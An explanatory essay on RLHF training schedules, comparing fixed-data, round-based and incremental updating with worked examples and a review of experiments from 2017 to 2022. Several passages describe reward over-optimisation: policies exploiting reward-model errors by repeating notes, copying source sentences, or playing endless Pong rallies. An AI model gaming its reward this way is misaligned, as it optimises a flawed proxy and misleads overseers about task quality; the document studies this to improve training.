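# Updating a model after each human rating or retraining it from scratch: which learns more from fewer ratings

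## How models learn from human ratings, and four schedules for updating them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards in 2011, and lists later uses in robotics, games, image generation and language models. In chatbots, the best-known case, RLHF is one part of post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on a very large body of text. Where software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can train on the result of the check. Judgements of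 tone, clarity or usefulness still have to come from people, or from models that imitate them.

A developer who trains a model on human ratings has to decide when to collect the ratings and when to train. They can collect all the ratings first and train once, stop at intervals to collect more and retrain, or adjust the model a little after every few ratings. The question is which schedule gives the best model for a given number of ratings.

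### From one choice to a trained model

A language model writes a response to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities that it computes. It therefore gives a probability to every possible response. Researchers call this way of choosing responses a policy, and RLHF trains the policy. The starting model is the policy before any training on ratings. It has usually learned from general text and then from a smaller set of example answers.

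*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI carried out in three steps with 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

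The basic unit of human effort is a comparison, in which a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare responses mainly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen response may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

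The second model is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers typically build it from a copy of a language model, with the part that predicts the next token removed and a small component that outputs a score put in its place. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(Y beats Y') = exp(r(Y)) / (exp(r(Y)) + exp(r(Y')))

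If the reward model gives response Y a score of 2 and response Y' a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person picks Y is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The predicted chance that they pick Y' is the remaining 27%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same percentages, since only the difference between the scores matters.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that it gives the choices people made the highest possible probability. The usual measure of error for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The error is 0.31 if the rater picks Y and 1.31 if the rater picks Y', and the larger error moves the weights further.

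Once the developer has a reward model, a person no longer has to rate every response. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives reducing human queries as the purpose of the reward model, but also describes a problem called over-optimisation. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, if the policy is trained against it for long enough, the score keeps rising while human approval levels off and then falls. Lambert gives the example of long, confident answers that score well and help nobody, and distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting because the policy does get better at the task the reward model sets, even though it is the wrong task.

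The usual protection is a penalty on moving too far from a reference model, most often the starting model. Developers measure the distance with the KL divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, then average over the responses that the policy itself produces. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The policy then maximises

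average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. Take the two responses above, and suppose that they are the only ones possible and the reference model finds them equally likely. With β at 5, the trained policy produces Y 55% of the time. With β at 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with β at 0.2, over 99%. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy bet almost everything on the reward model being right about Y.

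### Four schedules

In fixed-data training, which the papers call "offline", people rate only the starting model's responses, and they finish before training begins. Restarting in rounds has people rate the latest policy's responses in each round. The developer then discards that policy and trains a new one from the starting model on all the ratings so far. Continuing in rounds collects ratings in the same way but trains the latest policy further. Incremental training has no rounds, and the developer slightly updates the reward model, the policy or both each time new ratings arrive.

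| Schedule | Ratings | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data training | Collect all of them on the starting model's responses | Fit once | Train once, from the starting model |
| Restarting in rounds | Collect each round on the latest policy's responses; keep earlier rounds | Refit from its initial weights every round | Train again from the starting model every round |
| Continuing in rounds | Collect each round on the latest policy's responses; keep or drop earlier rounds | Usually refit every round | Train the latest policy further |
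| Incremental training | Collect a few at a time on the current policy's responses | Adjust slightly, no reset | Adjust slightly, no reset |

Models said to be updated "after each rating" are nearly always updated after a batch of ratings. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind comparison of several schedules, updates its incremental models after every 64 choices, each on a different prompt. Batching makes sense because a single choice is a noisy signal and the hardware handles many examples at once about as easily as one. The supply of human ratings can limit the frequency of updates even more. Lambert describes commercial contracts in which the vendor delivers ratings weekly, over perhaps six weeks, so the team buying them gets only a handful of chances to put a newer model in front of the raters.

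The word "online" has two meanings in these papers. Asghari and colleagues use it for incremental training, which keeps the model's current weights and adjusts them slightly. Chen and colleagues use it for a procedure that adds one comparison at a time but, at every step, refits the model from scratch to the entire history of ratings. Both methods collect ratings as they go.

### What the schedules mix together

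The schedules differ in which model's outputs people rate and in whether training keeps or resets the weights. Experiments often also vary which of the available outputs go to the raters. Any of these three differences could make a method learn faster, and they are easy to confuse.

Raters can judge responses from the starting model, the current policy, an older version of it, or an unrelated model. Responses are on-policy when the current version of the policy produced them. Lambert points out that people who collect preference data use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models, so a paper can call its ratings on-policy even when they are several updates old. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat their second and third steps indefinitely on the best policy so far, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only on example answers.

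A policy can write many responses to a prompt, but people will see only two of them. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The simplest approach picks a pair at random and relies on the policy's randomness to produce an informative contrast. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) calls this passive exploration. The alternative is to look for pairs on which the reward model is unsure. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several selection rules and found random pairing inefficient when ratings are limited. Any of the four schedules can use a selection rule, including fixed-data training, where the rule chooses among the starting model's responses.

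Whether to keep or reset the weights is two decisions, because the reward model and the policy each have their own. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a procedure with separate settings for how to combine old and new ratings, how to combine old and new reward models, and where the policy begins each round. Each new reward model begins from the same initial weights. The policy can begin from the starting model, the latest policy, or a blend of earlier weights, which is a middle ground between restarting and continuing.

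In their design, the KL penalty keeps a policy that restarts close to the original starting model, but keeps one that continues close to the model it was at the start of the round. A policy that continues for four rounds can therefore drift a modest distance each time and end up far from the original model without ever receiving a large penalty. Any comparison of the two policies thus involves different penalties as well as different starting weights.

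Most published comparisons change more than one of these variables at once. Going from fixed-data training to incremental training changes which model's outputs people rate, and it also means that training is no longer a single run from the starting model. Going from restarting in rounds to incremental training ends the resets, but it also means that the rated outputs come from a more recent version of the policy, which changes every few dozen ratings instead of every few thousand. Asghari and colleagues' incremental method also adds a small constant to the policy's training signal, and the team tuned each method separately by trial and error. Comparing methods this way is sensible for finding out which complete system works best, but poor for finding out why.

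Some comparisons between schedules come closer to isolating a single difference. Comparing fixed-data training with restarting in rounds, using random pairs in both, nearly isolates the effect of which model's outputs people rate, because every policy in both schedules begins from the starting model. Comparing restarting with continuing, using the same rule for keeping old ratings, nearly isolates the effect of the weights from which each round begins, apart from the KL reference. Even then, the two schedules match only in the first round, because afterward their policies differ and generate different responses for people to rate.

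### Ratings and computing are separate costs

Sample efficiency is how good a policy becomes for a given number of human ratings. Theorists use a stricter measure, sample complexity, which Chen and colleagues define as the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. Neither measure includes processor time, so a method can do very well on both and still need too much computation to be practical.

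Restarting from scratch can greatly increase computation without requiring more human ratings. Suppose a developer collects 200,000 comparisons under every schedule, and each fit of the reward model passes once through all the ratings collected so far. Fixed-data training processes 200,000 comparisons. Restarting after every 25,000 means eight fits of growing size, which process 900,000 comparisons in all. Restarting after every 64 means 3,125 fits, which process roughly 313 million comparisons, plus 3,125 complete training runs for the policy. Asghari and colleagues call frequent retraining "computationally onerous" and propose incremental training to keep the rated responses fresh without that computation. An incremental reward model that uses each comparison once processes only 200,000.

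Human ratings take money and time to collect, and time is the harder constraint. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, put the cost of a comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, so 200,000 would cost $20,000 to $140,000. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Each comparison took the Skywork annotators between ten seconds and five minutes, and fewer than 20 trained people needed roughly nine months for the whole job. Finding more people who can judge a difficult proof or a long program is slower than renting more processors, and Lambert reports that buyers must book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

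Many teams have AI models do some or all of the rating, which gives them less reason to save human ratings. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies divide the work between humans and AI. Some comparisons also teach a model more than others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial set, so the number of ratings is only a rough measure of how much a model could have learned.

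The expense also shapes the research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains that the cost of human data had kept people from measuring over-optimisation carefully, and it uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. Simulated raters are now common. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one they were training, and fitted it to real human feedback. Wolf and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters to judge a policy with 410 million. A simulated rater makes it practical to run the same experiment under several schedules. It also responds immediately, at any hour, and applies the same standard throughout, so a schedule that depends on a steady supply of quick, consistent ratings looks better than it would with human raters.

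## A worked example of finding and correcting a wrong prediction

The main argument for frequent updates is that people then rate the model's current outputs, so they see its mistakes quickly. A constructed example, small enough to work through by hand, shows how large this effect can be and what its limits are.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only four styles, A, B, C and D. Each style has a true reward, the score that would correctly predict people's choices in the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer has fitted a reward model to some early comparisons. It scores A and B correctly, but C far too high and D far too low. Such mistakes are most likely on rare styles, because the early comparisons contain few of them. In 200 random pairs of answers from the starting model, C is paired with B about four times.

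| Style | True reward | Reward model's score | Share of starting model's responses | Share of trained policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 48% | 9% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 48% | 69% |
| C | −1 | 2 | 2% | 21% |
| D | 2 | −1 | 2% | 0.05% |

The developer now trains the policy with a KL weight β of 0.5, so the best policy multiplies each starting share by exp(2r) before rescaling. A stays at 48, B grows from 48 to 355, C grows from 2 to 109, and D shrinks from 2 to 0.27. Dividing each by their total, 512, gives the last column.

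During this training, the reward model's average score rises from 0.50 to 1.12, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.48. This is a small example of over-optimisation. The policy has moved towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly, although the reward model itself is no worse than before. Its scores were off by an average of 0.12 for the starting model's responses and are off by an average of 0.64 for the trained policy's.

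### Correcting the overrated style

If the developer draws two responses at random from the trained policy, the chance of getting one C and one B is 2 × 0.213 × 0.693, or about 30%. With the starting model, it is 2 × 0.02 × 0.48, or about 2%. The reward model gives C a 73% chance of winning such a comparison. The true chance is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(1)), or about 12%, so raters will usually prefer B, contrary to the prediction.

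Each contradiction moves the score. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold B's score at 1 and adjust only C's, with a step size of 0.5. When the rater picks B, C's score falls by 0.5 times the probability that the model had given to C, which is 0.37 for the first comparison. When the rater picks C, the score rises by 0.5 times the probability that the model had given to B, or 0.13. Since raters pick B 88% of the time, the expected change is a fall of 0.31. Replacing every choice by its expected effect in this way gives the following scores for C:

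2 → 1.69 → 1.42 → 1.18 → 0.97

After four comparisons between styles B and C, the reward model correctly ranks C below B. One in every three or four pairs from the trained policy compares these two styles, so collecting four comparisons takes about 14 ratings, compared with about 208 using pairs from the starting model.

The figure of 14 assumes that the policy stays the same while people rate it. If the developer also retrains the policy after every C-B comparison, C's share drops from 21% to 13%, then 8%, then 5%, and collecting the four comparisons takes about 28 ratings. The correction slows down because the policy has stopped producing most of the bad responses. By the end, the policy's average true reward is 0.82, up from 0.48.

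Other simplifications matter more. Comparisons of C with A also lower C's score by about as much. Counting them reduces the two totals to roughly 12 and 104 ratings, so the trained policy's advantage falls from fifteenfold to ninefold. In a real network the four scores share the same weights, so a correction to C can also make the scores of unrated styles more or less accurate.

### Why the underrated style stays hidden

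D is the best of the four styles, and the reward model's error on it is as large as its error on C. But the trained policy produces D about once in 1,900 responses, so D appears in roughly one pair per thousand. Without comparisons, D's score stays at −1, so the policy still rarely produces it. Because the policy produces overrated responses more often than underrated ones, new ratings correct scores that are too high but can leave scores that are too low unchanged.

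If the reward model has C exactly right but D remains undiscovered, the best policy it can lead to has an average true reward of 0.88, compared with 1.12 if it had D right as well.

The starting model is actually the better source of ratings for D. It includes D in about 4% of pairs, some forty times as often as the trained policy. A developer could also take one response from each model:

| Source of the two responses | Pairs of C with B | Pairs of D with B |
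|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Both from the trained policy | 29.5% | 0.07% |
| One from each | 11.6% | 1.4% |

Mixed pairs give up more than half of the C-B comparisons and in return make D-B comparisons about twenty times as common.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit in general terms: training on current responses exposes ranking failures that fixed comparisons tend to miss, but it depends on what the model produces. Choosing pairs that the reward model is uncertain about, as Asghari and colleagues do, helps only if the policy has written responses worth comparing. Even sixteen responses from the trained policy would include a D less than 1% of the time.

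### What a fixed set of ratings has to cover

Theorists call this problem coverage. A set of rated responses covers a policy well if the responses that the policy favours are not too rare in the set. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage training on a fixed set of comparisons requires. The strictest version, global coverage, requires a number C_glo such that, for every prompt, every response and every policy that training might return,

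policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it ≤ C_glo

In the example, C_glo is 50, because a policy could produce only C or only D, and the starting model produces each of them 2% of the time. Song and colleagues proved that the gap between the resulting policy and the best one is at most proportional to C_glo times the square root of the average squared error on the rated responses. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and a good one may have a tiny probability under the starting model, so C_glo can make the bound too large to be useful.

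Global coverage is necessary for methods that skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It replaces the reward with β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's, and adjusts the policy until these values predict the raters' choices. Song and colleagues showed how DPO can fail using an example with three responses, one of which the starting model never produces. A policy can match the ratings of the other two almost perfectly while giving each slightly too little probability. The leftover probability goes to the third response, which nobody has rated, and this makes the KL divergence from the starting model infinite.

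Reinforcement learning against a reward model needs less coverage from the human ratings. It draws responses from the current policy as it trains, so it can measure and directly penalise the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward model's scores have an upper limit, this penalty keeps the policy within a known distance of the starting model, and the ratings only have to cover policies within that distance. The human ratings are the same fixed set in both cases. Song and colleagues call this method "online" because the responses are fresh, although no person rates them.

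They also tested a hybrid that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unrated responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for ordinary DPO, and a KL divergence of 49 instead of 69. Part of the benefit credited to fresh ratings may therefore come from fresh responses alone, which require computation but no human effort. But unrated responses could not have corrected C in the example, because the reward model that scores them is the source of the mistake.

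### Adding a bonus for exploration

Collecting ratings continuously does not guarantee good coverage either. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025) analyses online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, adds one comparison to the set and refits. In one constructed case, there are only two responses and the starting model rarely produces the better one. For up to ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy so far falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds with β at 0.02, and about 134,000 with β at 0.01. The same result holds for fixed-data DPO and for DPO in large batches, so fresher responses do not help in this case, because the better response may never appear and so never be rated.

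Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), changes online DPO in two ways. It takes one response from the current policy and the other from the starting model, like the mixed pairs in the table above. It also adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × (sum of the logarithms of the policy's probabilities for the starting-model responses drawn so far)

Minimising this sum makes the policy less likely to repeat what the starting model already produces, as far as the ratings allow, and α sets the strength of this effect. Suppose that C's score is now right and that nobody has yet rated D. Scores of −1 and 2 for D fit the ratings equally well. With a score of 2, the trained policy produces A 9% of the time and B 69%, compared with 12% and 88% with a score of −1. This lowers the extra term, so XPO gives D the higher score and the policy starts producing it. The policy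 has then found a good response, unless D is bad, in which case raters reject it and its score falls as C's did. Theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. It may overrate an unknown response, but ratings of the policy's current responses correct that kind of error well.

Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on coverage by the best possible mixture of responses, regardless of what the starting model produces. In the four-style example, an equal mixture of the styles lowers the number from 50 to 4.

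Li and Yan (2025) later found gaps in the remedy. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, they built a case where comparing against the starting model gives almost no information. The starting model nearly always produces a very poor response, and two much better responses differ by 2 points. If the better two have rewards of 10 and 8 and the poor one has 0, they beat it 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, and it would take thousands of ratings to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. Li and Yan proved that the number of rounds this difficulty can last grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

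Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail for a different reason. Chen and colleagues describe VPO, which draws responses this way and adds its bonus while fitting the reward model. Li and Yan gave an example in which VPO has uncertain estimates of how two poor responses compare with a good one. It therefore generates the two poor responses, and raters compare them with each other, which gives no information about the good one. Li and Yan instead propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it. Because that earlier policy also improves over time, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative.

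Li, Oh and Li (2025) raised a more basic objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They proved that one common form of bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty. That bonus favours reward models under which the best achievable score is high, but adding the same constant to every score increases the bonus without changing the policy. The objection does not seem to apply to XPO's extra term, which contains only the policy's probabilities and so is unaffected by such constants. In their experiments, though, the best version of their corrected bonus outperformed XPO.

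In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same mixed pairs without a bonus, training the policy on the best current estimate of what people prefer. They proved that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. The KL penalty makes this possible because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can never make a response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the starting model does. The starting model therefore keeps producing examples of the responses the best policy is likely to give.

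The drawback is a factor of exp(1/β) in the bound. Their simulations used a β of 1, where the factor is 2.7, and greedy sampling did only slightly worse than methods with a bonus. According to Li and Yan, OpenAI's best setting for its instruction-following models was about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02 the factor is exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound too loose to be useful in practice. Xie and colleagues designed XPO for this range of β.

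With real language models the gains have been small so far. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* compares XPO with DPO, both run in rounds, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a simulated rater. After three rounds XPO had a win rate of 73.0% and DPO 72.4%, and XPO's answers were slightly longer. In a separate test of DPO, the win rate over the starting model after three rounds was 91.2% when both responses in each pair came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. The mixed pairs, which protect against missing D, did slightly worse overall in this test. The results could mean that few prompts had a much better answer among the rare ones, or that the bonus was too weak to find it.

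### What resetting the weights has to do with it

Correcting C required a policy that produced C often and a reward model that took the new ratings into account before the policy produced more. It did not require keeping the weights.

If a developer retrains from scratch after every rating, the new policy produces C often as long as the refitted reward model overrates it. Raters then rate C next, so they see much the same responses as they would under incremental training.

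Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved this intuition for a simplified class of policies in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round of their procedure, the latest policy generates a batch of response pairs, raters compare them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch alone, with the original starting model as the reference. The training problem has a single best solution, so the starting weights don't affect the result. Each round benefits from earlier ones only because a better policy generates its responses, and this is enough for rapid improvement.

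Leaving out constants, a fixed set needs about C/ε² comparisons to get within an error of ε, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target policy. Refreshing in rounds needs about R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R is the size of the region that contains the target. With C at 10,000, R at 10 and ε at 0.1, the fixed set needs a million comparisons and refreshing needs about 46,000. Both methods need a first batch of roughly C comparisons before they can improve, so refreshing still takes many comparisons when the starting model rarely produces the right responses.

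Resetting may even extract more from each rating. With the small steps used above, ten comparisons with B lower C's score only to 0.14, still more than a point too high. Fitting a reward model fully to the expected results of those ten comparisons would put C at −1. Real choices are noisier than expected results. If B and C are compared only four times, there is a 60% chance that B wins all four, and an unrestrained full fit would then push C's score down without limit. Small steps protect against overreacting to a few ratings, but so would a penalty on extreme scores.

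Keeping the policy's weights can also do harm if the KL reference is updated along with them. Kim and colleagues warn that the effects of successive rounds then multiply. In the example, a second round with the same reward model and no new ratings would raise C's share from 21% to 69%, because training would apply the factor exp(2r), based on the same mistaken score, a second time.

Resetting after every rating is difficult because it takes so much computation. With 200,000 ratings and a single pass through the data in each refit, the reward model would process a rating about 20 billion times, compared with 200,000 times if it were updated incrementally. The developer would also have to train 200,000 policies.

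On this argument, incremental training saves human ratings because the model can be updated often, since keeping its weights avoids the computation of retraining from scratch. Whether this makes the model less accurate depends on how much a reward model can learn from ratings it sees only once.

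## Experiments from 2017 to 2022, from game-playing agents to weekly retraining

The best-known early evidence for rating a model's current outputs comes from video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks using human choices instead of the score. People watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and each Atari game used about 5,500 choices.

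The policy and the reward model trained side by side without resets, so this was incremental training, but the reward model trained on choices more than once. For Atari, it looped continuously over the latest 3,000 choices, and the team's reported speeds imply that it processed each one about 900 times on average.

The first 500 comparisons for each Atari game used clips from an untrained policy, so that the reward model had learned something before the policy began to train. The team then collected ratings less often, at half the initial rate after 5 million frames of play and a quarter after 15 million. They wanted a good reward model early, but also wanted to keep some ratings for situations that only a better player would reach.

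"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also tested whether the timing of the ratings mattered, by training policies with all the choices collected at the start of training. A program replaced the human raters and chose whichever clip had the higher true score. These policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same movements.

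Christiano and colleagues explained that a policy gets into different situations as it learns. A reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of what makes play good, and a policy that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. They concluded that people have to give feedback throughout training.

The Pong failure looks more like the underrated style D in the worked example than the overrated style C. An untrained player moves its paddle at random, so it probably loses many points and wins very few, and the early clips contain little evidence that winning is good. Fresh ratings could fix this in Pong because a player that learns to return the ball more often will sometimes get it past the opponent, and a rater can then see it win a point. In the worked example, learning about A, B or C did not make the policy more likely to produce D.

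The test changed very little besides whose outputs the raters saw. The policy kept its weights in both versions, and raters made a similar number of choices (5,000 at the start in one version, 5,500 spread over training in the other). The team tested how clips were selected separately. They normally sent raters the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

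But an untrained network is a very poor source of clips. A language model already trained on a large body of text writes a decent answer fairly often, so ratings of its early responses should cover much more of what a good policy will do. The simulated rater also answered immediately and never made a mistake. In the main experiments, real people's ratings were usually about as useful as the simulated rater's or slightly less useful. The team suggested that this was partly because contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the ratings in a short part of the policy's training.

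Computing was already a large part of the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run used about $25 of computing and that 5,000 choices took $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Restarting the policy after every 500 choices would have required eleven runs, or about $275 of computing.

### GPT-2 with ratings before or during training

Two years later, several of the same researchers repeated the comparison with a language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. The tasks were continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. For each label, a person read four responses and picked the best.

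With live collection, the policy trained in a single run of 2 million responses while people rated its current output. After the initial batch of labels, the team planned to collect three quarters of the rest by the halfway point of the run, and they paused training whenever the labellers fell behind. They fitted the reward model 20 times, each time starting from the original language model with a new output layer and making one pass through all the labels collected so far. The policy kept its weights each time, so its training continued over twenty short rounds. In the fixed-data version, people rated only the original model's responses, before the policy began to train.

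Labellers then compared the finished policies on 1,024 passages or articles, with three people voting on each:

| Task | Labels per policy | Live collection preferred | Fixed data preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

On the style tasks, it made no difference when people gave their ratings. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this was because the tasks needed so little data. Another of their results supports this explanation, since fixed-data policies trained on 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with those trained on 5,000. If four times as many labels hardly help, a more efficient schedule has little room to improve the results. The two schedules might have differed with 1,000 labels, but the team compared them only at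 5,000.

Live collection won on both summarisation datasets, which is better evidence for it than the size of either win. The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts, but its table of results gives 64%. Each figure compares a single training run with another, because repeating a run with human raters was expensive, and the runs varied a lot. On the Reddit posts, a live-collection policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one with 30,000. The extra labels are unlikely to have done harm, so a gap of that size can apparently arise by chance. On the news articles, live collection also led by three points on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this gap might be mostly noise, and a live-collection policy with only 15,000 labels scored higher than both of the policies compared.

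The labellers may also have been rewarding the wrong thing. The live-collection policies with 60,000 labels had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, but liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The team checked 30 of the copied summaries from each dataset and found that they were usually accurate, whereas the fixed-data policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. The researchers suspected that some labellers were just checking for copying, which is quick to do. Live collection may therefore have been better at producing what the labellers rewarded, even though that was not quite what the researchers wanted.

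Live collection was hard to run because collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy all had to work at the same time, and a bug in any of them stopped all three. The researchers often had to switch back to fixed data for a while to find a fault.

Quality control was also harder. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labellers, mixed in test questions with known answers to catch careless work. The responses in these questions came from the original model, so nobody could tell them from the real ones at the start of training, but the difference grew as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

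In one live training run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever labellers liked least. The same error reversed the KL penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and soon the policy wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep, so nobody noticed until training was over.

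Ziegler and colleagues decided to work in batches from then on, alternating between collecting ratings and training the policy. A batch can take days, which leaves time to check the labellers. They noted that the reward model could still be retrained from scratch on all the data each time, because human labels are too expensive for the total to get very large. They also cited an earlier dialogue experiment in which, in simulation, batches had worked about as well as live collection.

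OpenAI's next paper on the subject, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), describes policies trained on a larger and more carefully collected set of comparisons. People preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones. So much else had changed since the earlier paper that the two can't be used to compare batch collection with live collection.

### Twenty-three rounds with one rater

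OpenAI released its code for the fixed-data version, and one user, Gwern Branwen, used it to alternate manually between rating and retraining. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes this attempt, made between November 2019 and January 2020, to improve folk tunes written by a small GPT-2. The model had already been trained on tunes in ABC notation, which writes music as text. Branwen, the only rater, listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose the better one. This became too tiring after roughly 200 choices, or an hour.

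The project took about 23 rounds, more than 40 hours of listening and 7,429 ratings. The rating count is a little high because Branwen recorded each tie as two ratings. In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the trained policy's tunes to the starting model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. If the two were equally good, chance could easily produce a result between 43% and 57%, so training had made no clear difference and had certainly not produced a large improvement.

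According to the published settings, Branwen fitted a new reward model to the whole file of ratings in each round, then trained a new policy starting from the folk-music model. Only the ratings carried over between rounds, so each round was a restart. Branwen did, however, retrain the folk-music model during the project to fix a problem with spaces in the notation.

Nearly every run that went on long enough collapsed. The policy eventually produced nothing but a pattern that the reward model overrated, typically one note or a short phrase repeated over and over. Branwen would mark examples of the pattern as bad and start again. The new reward model scored that pattern low, but a day or two later the new policy would collapse into a different one. Branwen also tried a blacklist of bad patterns and a stronger KL penalty, but neither stopped the collapses.

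This process kept repeating the correction of style C from the worked example. Fresh ratings fixed each mistake, and Branwen thought the reward model was slowly improving, since the patterns that exploited it became more complicated. But each run took about a day and exposed only one new mistake. Keeping the policy's weights would hardly have helped, because a policy that only repeats one note gives a rater nothing to compare.

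Branwen mainly blamed a shortage of ratings. OpenAI had used 60,000 labels for summaries, and musical taste is probably harder to learn. Branwen's pairs were also less informative than OpenAI's. When two responses continue the same passage, a rater's choice gives information about the part that differs, but Branwen compared unrelated tunes, which differ in many ways at once.

The automatic ratings may have made this worse. To save time, Branwen used a script that marked tunes as losers if they contained notation errors or blacklisted patterns. About 18,000 of the final 25,508 ratings came from this script, and Branwen wondered whether the reward model had mostly learned to spot bad notation. Branwen also regretted choosing the training settings by intuition instead of searching for better ones.

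Branwen also objected that reinforcement learning gives a policy no extra reward for finding a second high-scoring tune once it has found one, so a long run yields very few new examples to rate. Branwen proposed adjusting many tunes directly to raise their predicted scores, which should reveal many of the reward model's mistakes at once.

The experiment had no fixed-data version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the rounds helped. One person did all the rating, and the training ran on two consumer graphics cards with much smaller batches than OpenAI used. The experiment does show that someone can keep collecting fresh ratings and correcting the errors they reveal without ever getting a reward model good enough to train against. With about 320 hand ratings per round, the reward model may have learned what made the last failure bad without ever learning what made a tune good.

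### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic tried rounds on a much larger scale when Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with the chatbot and chose between two possible replies at each turn.

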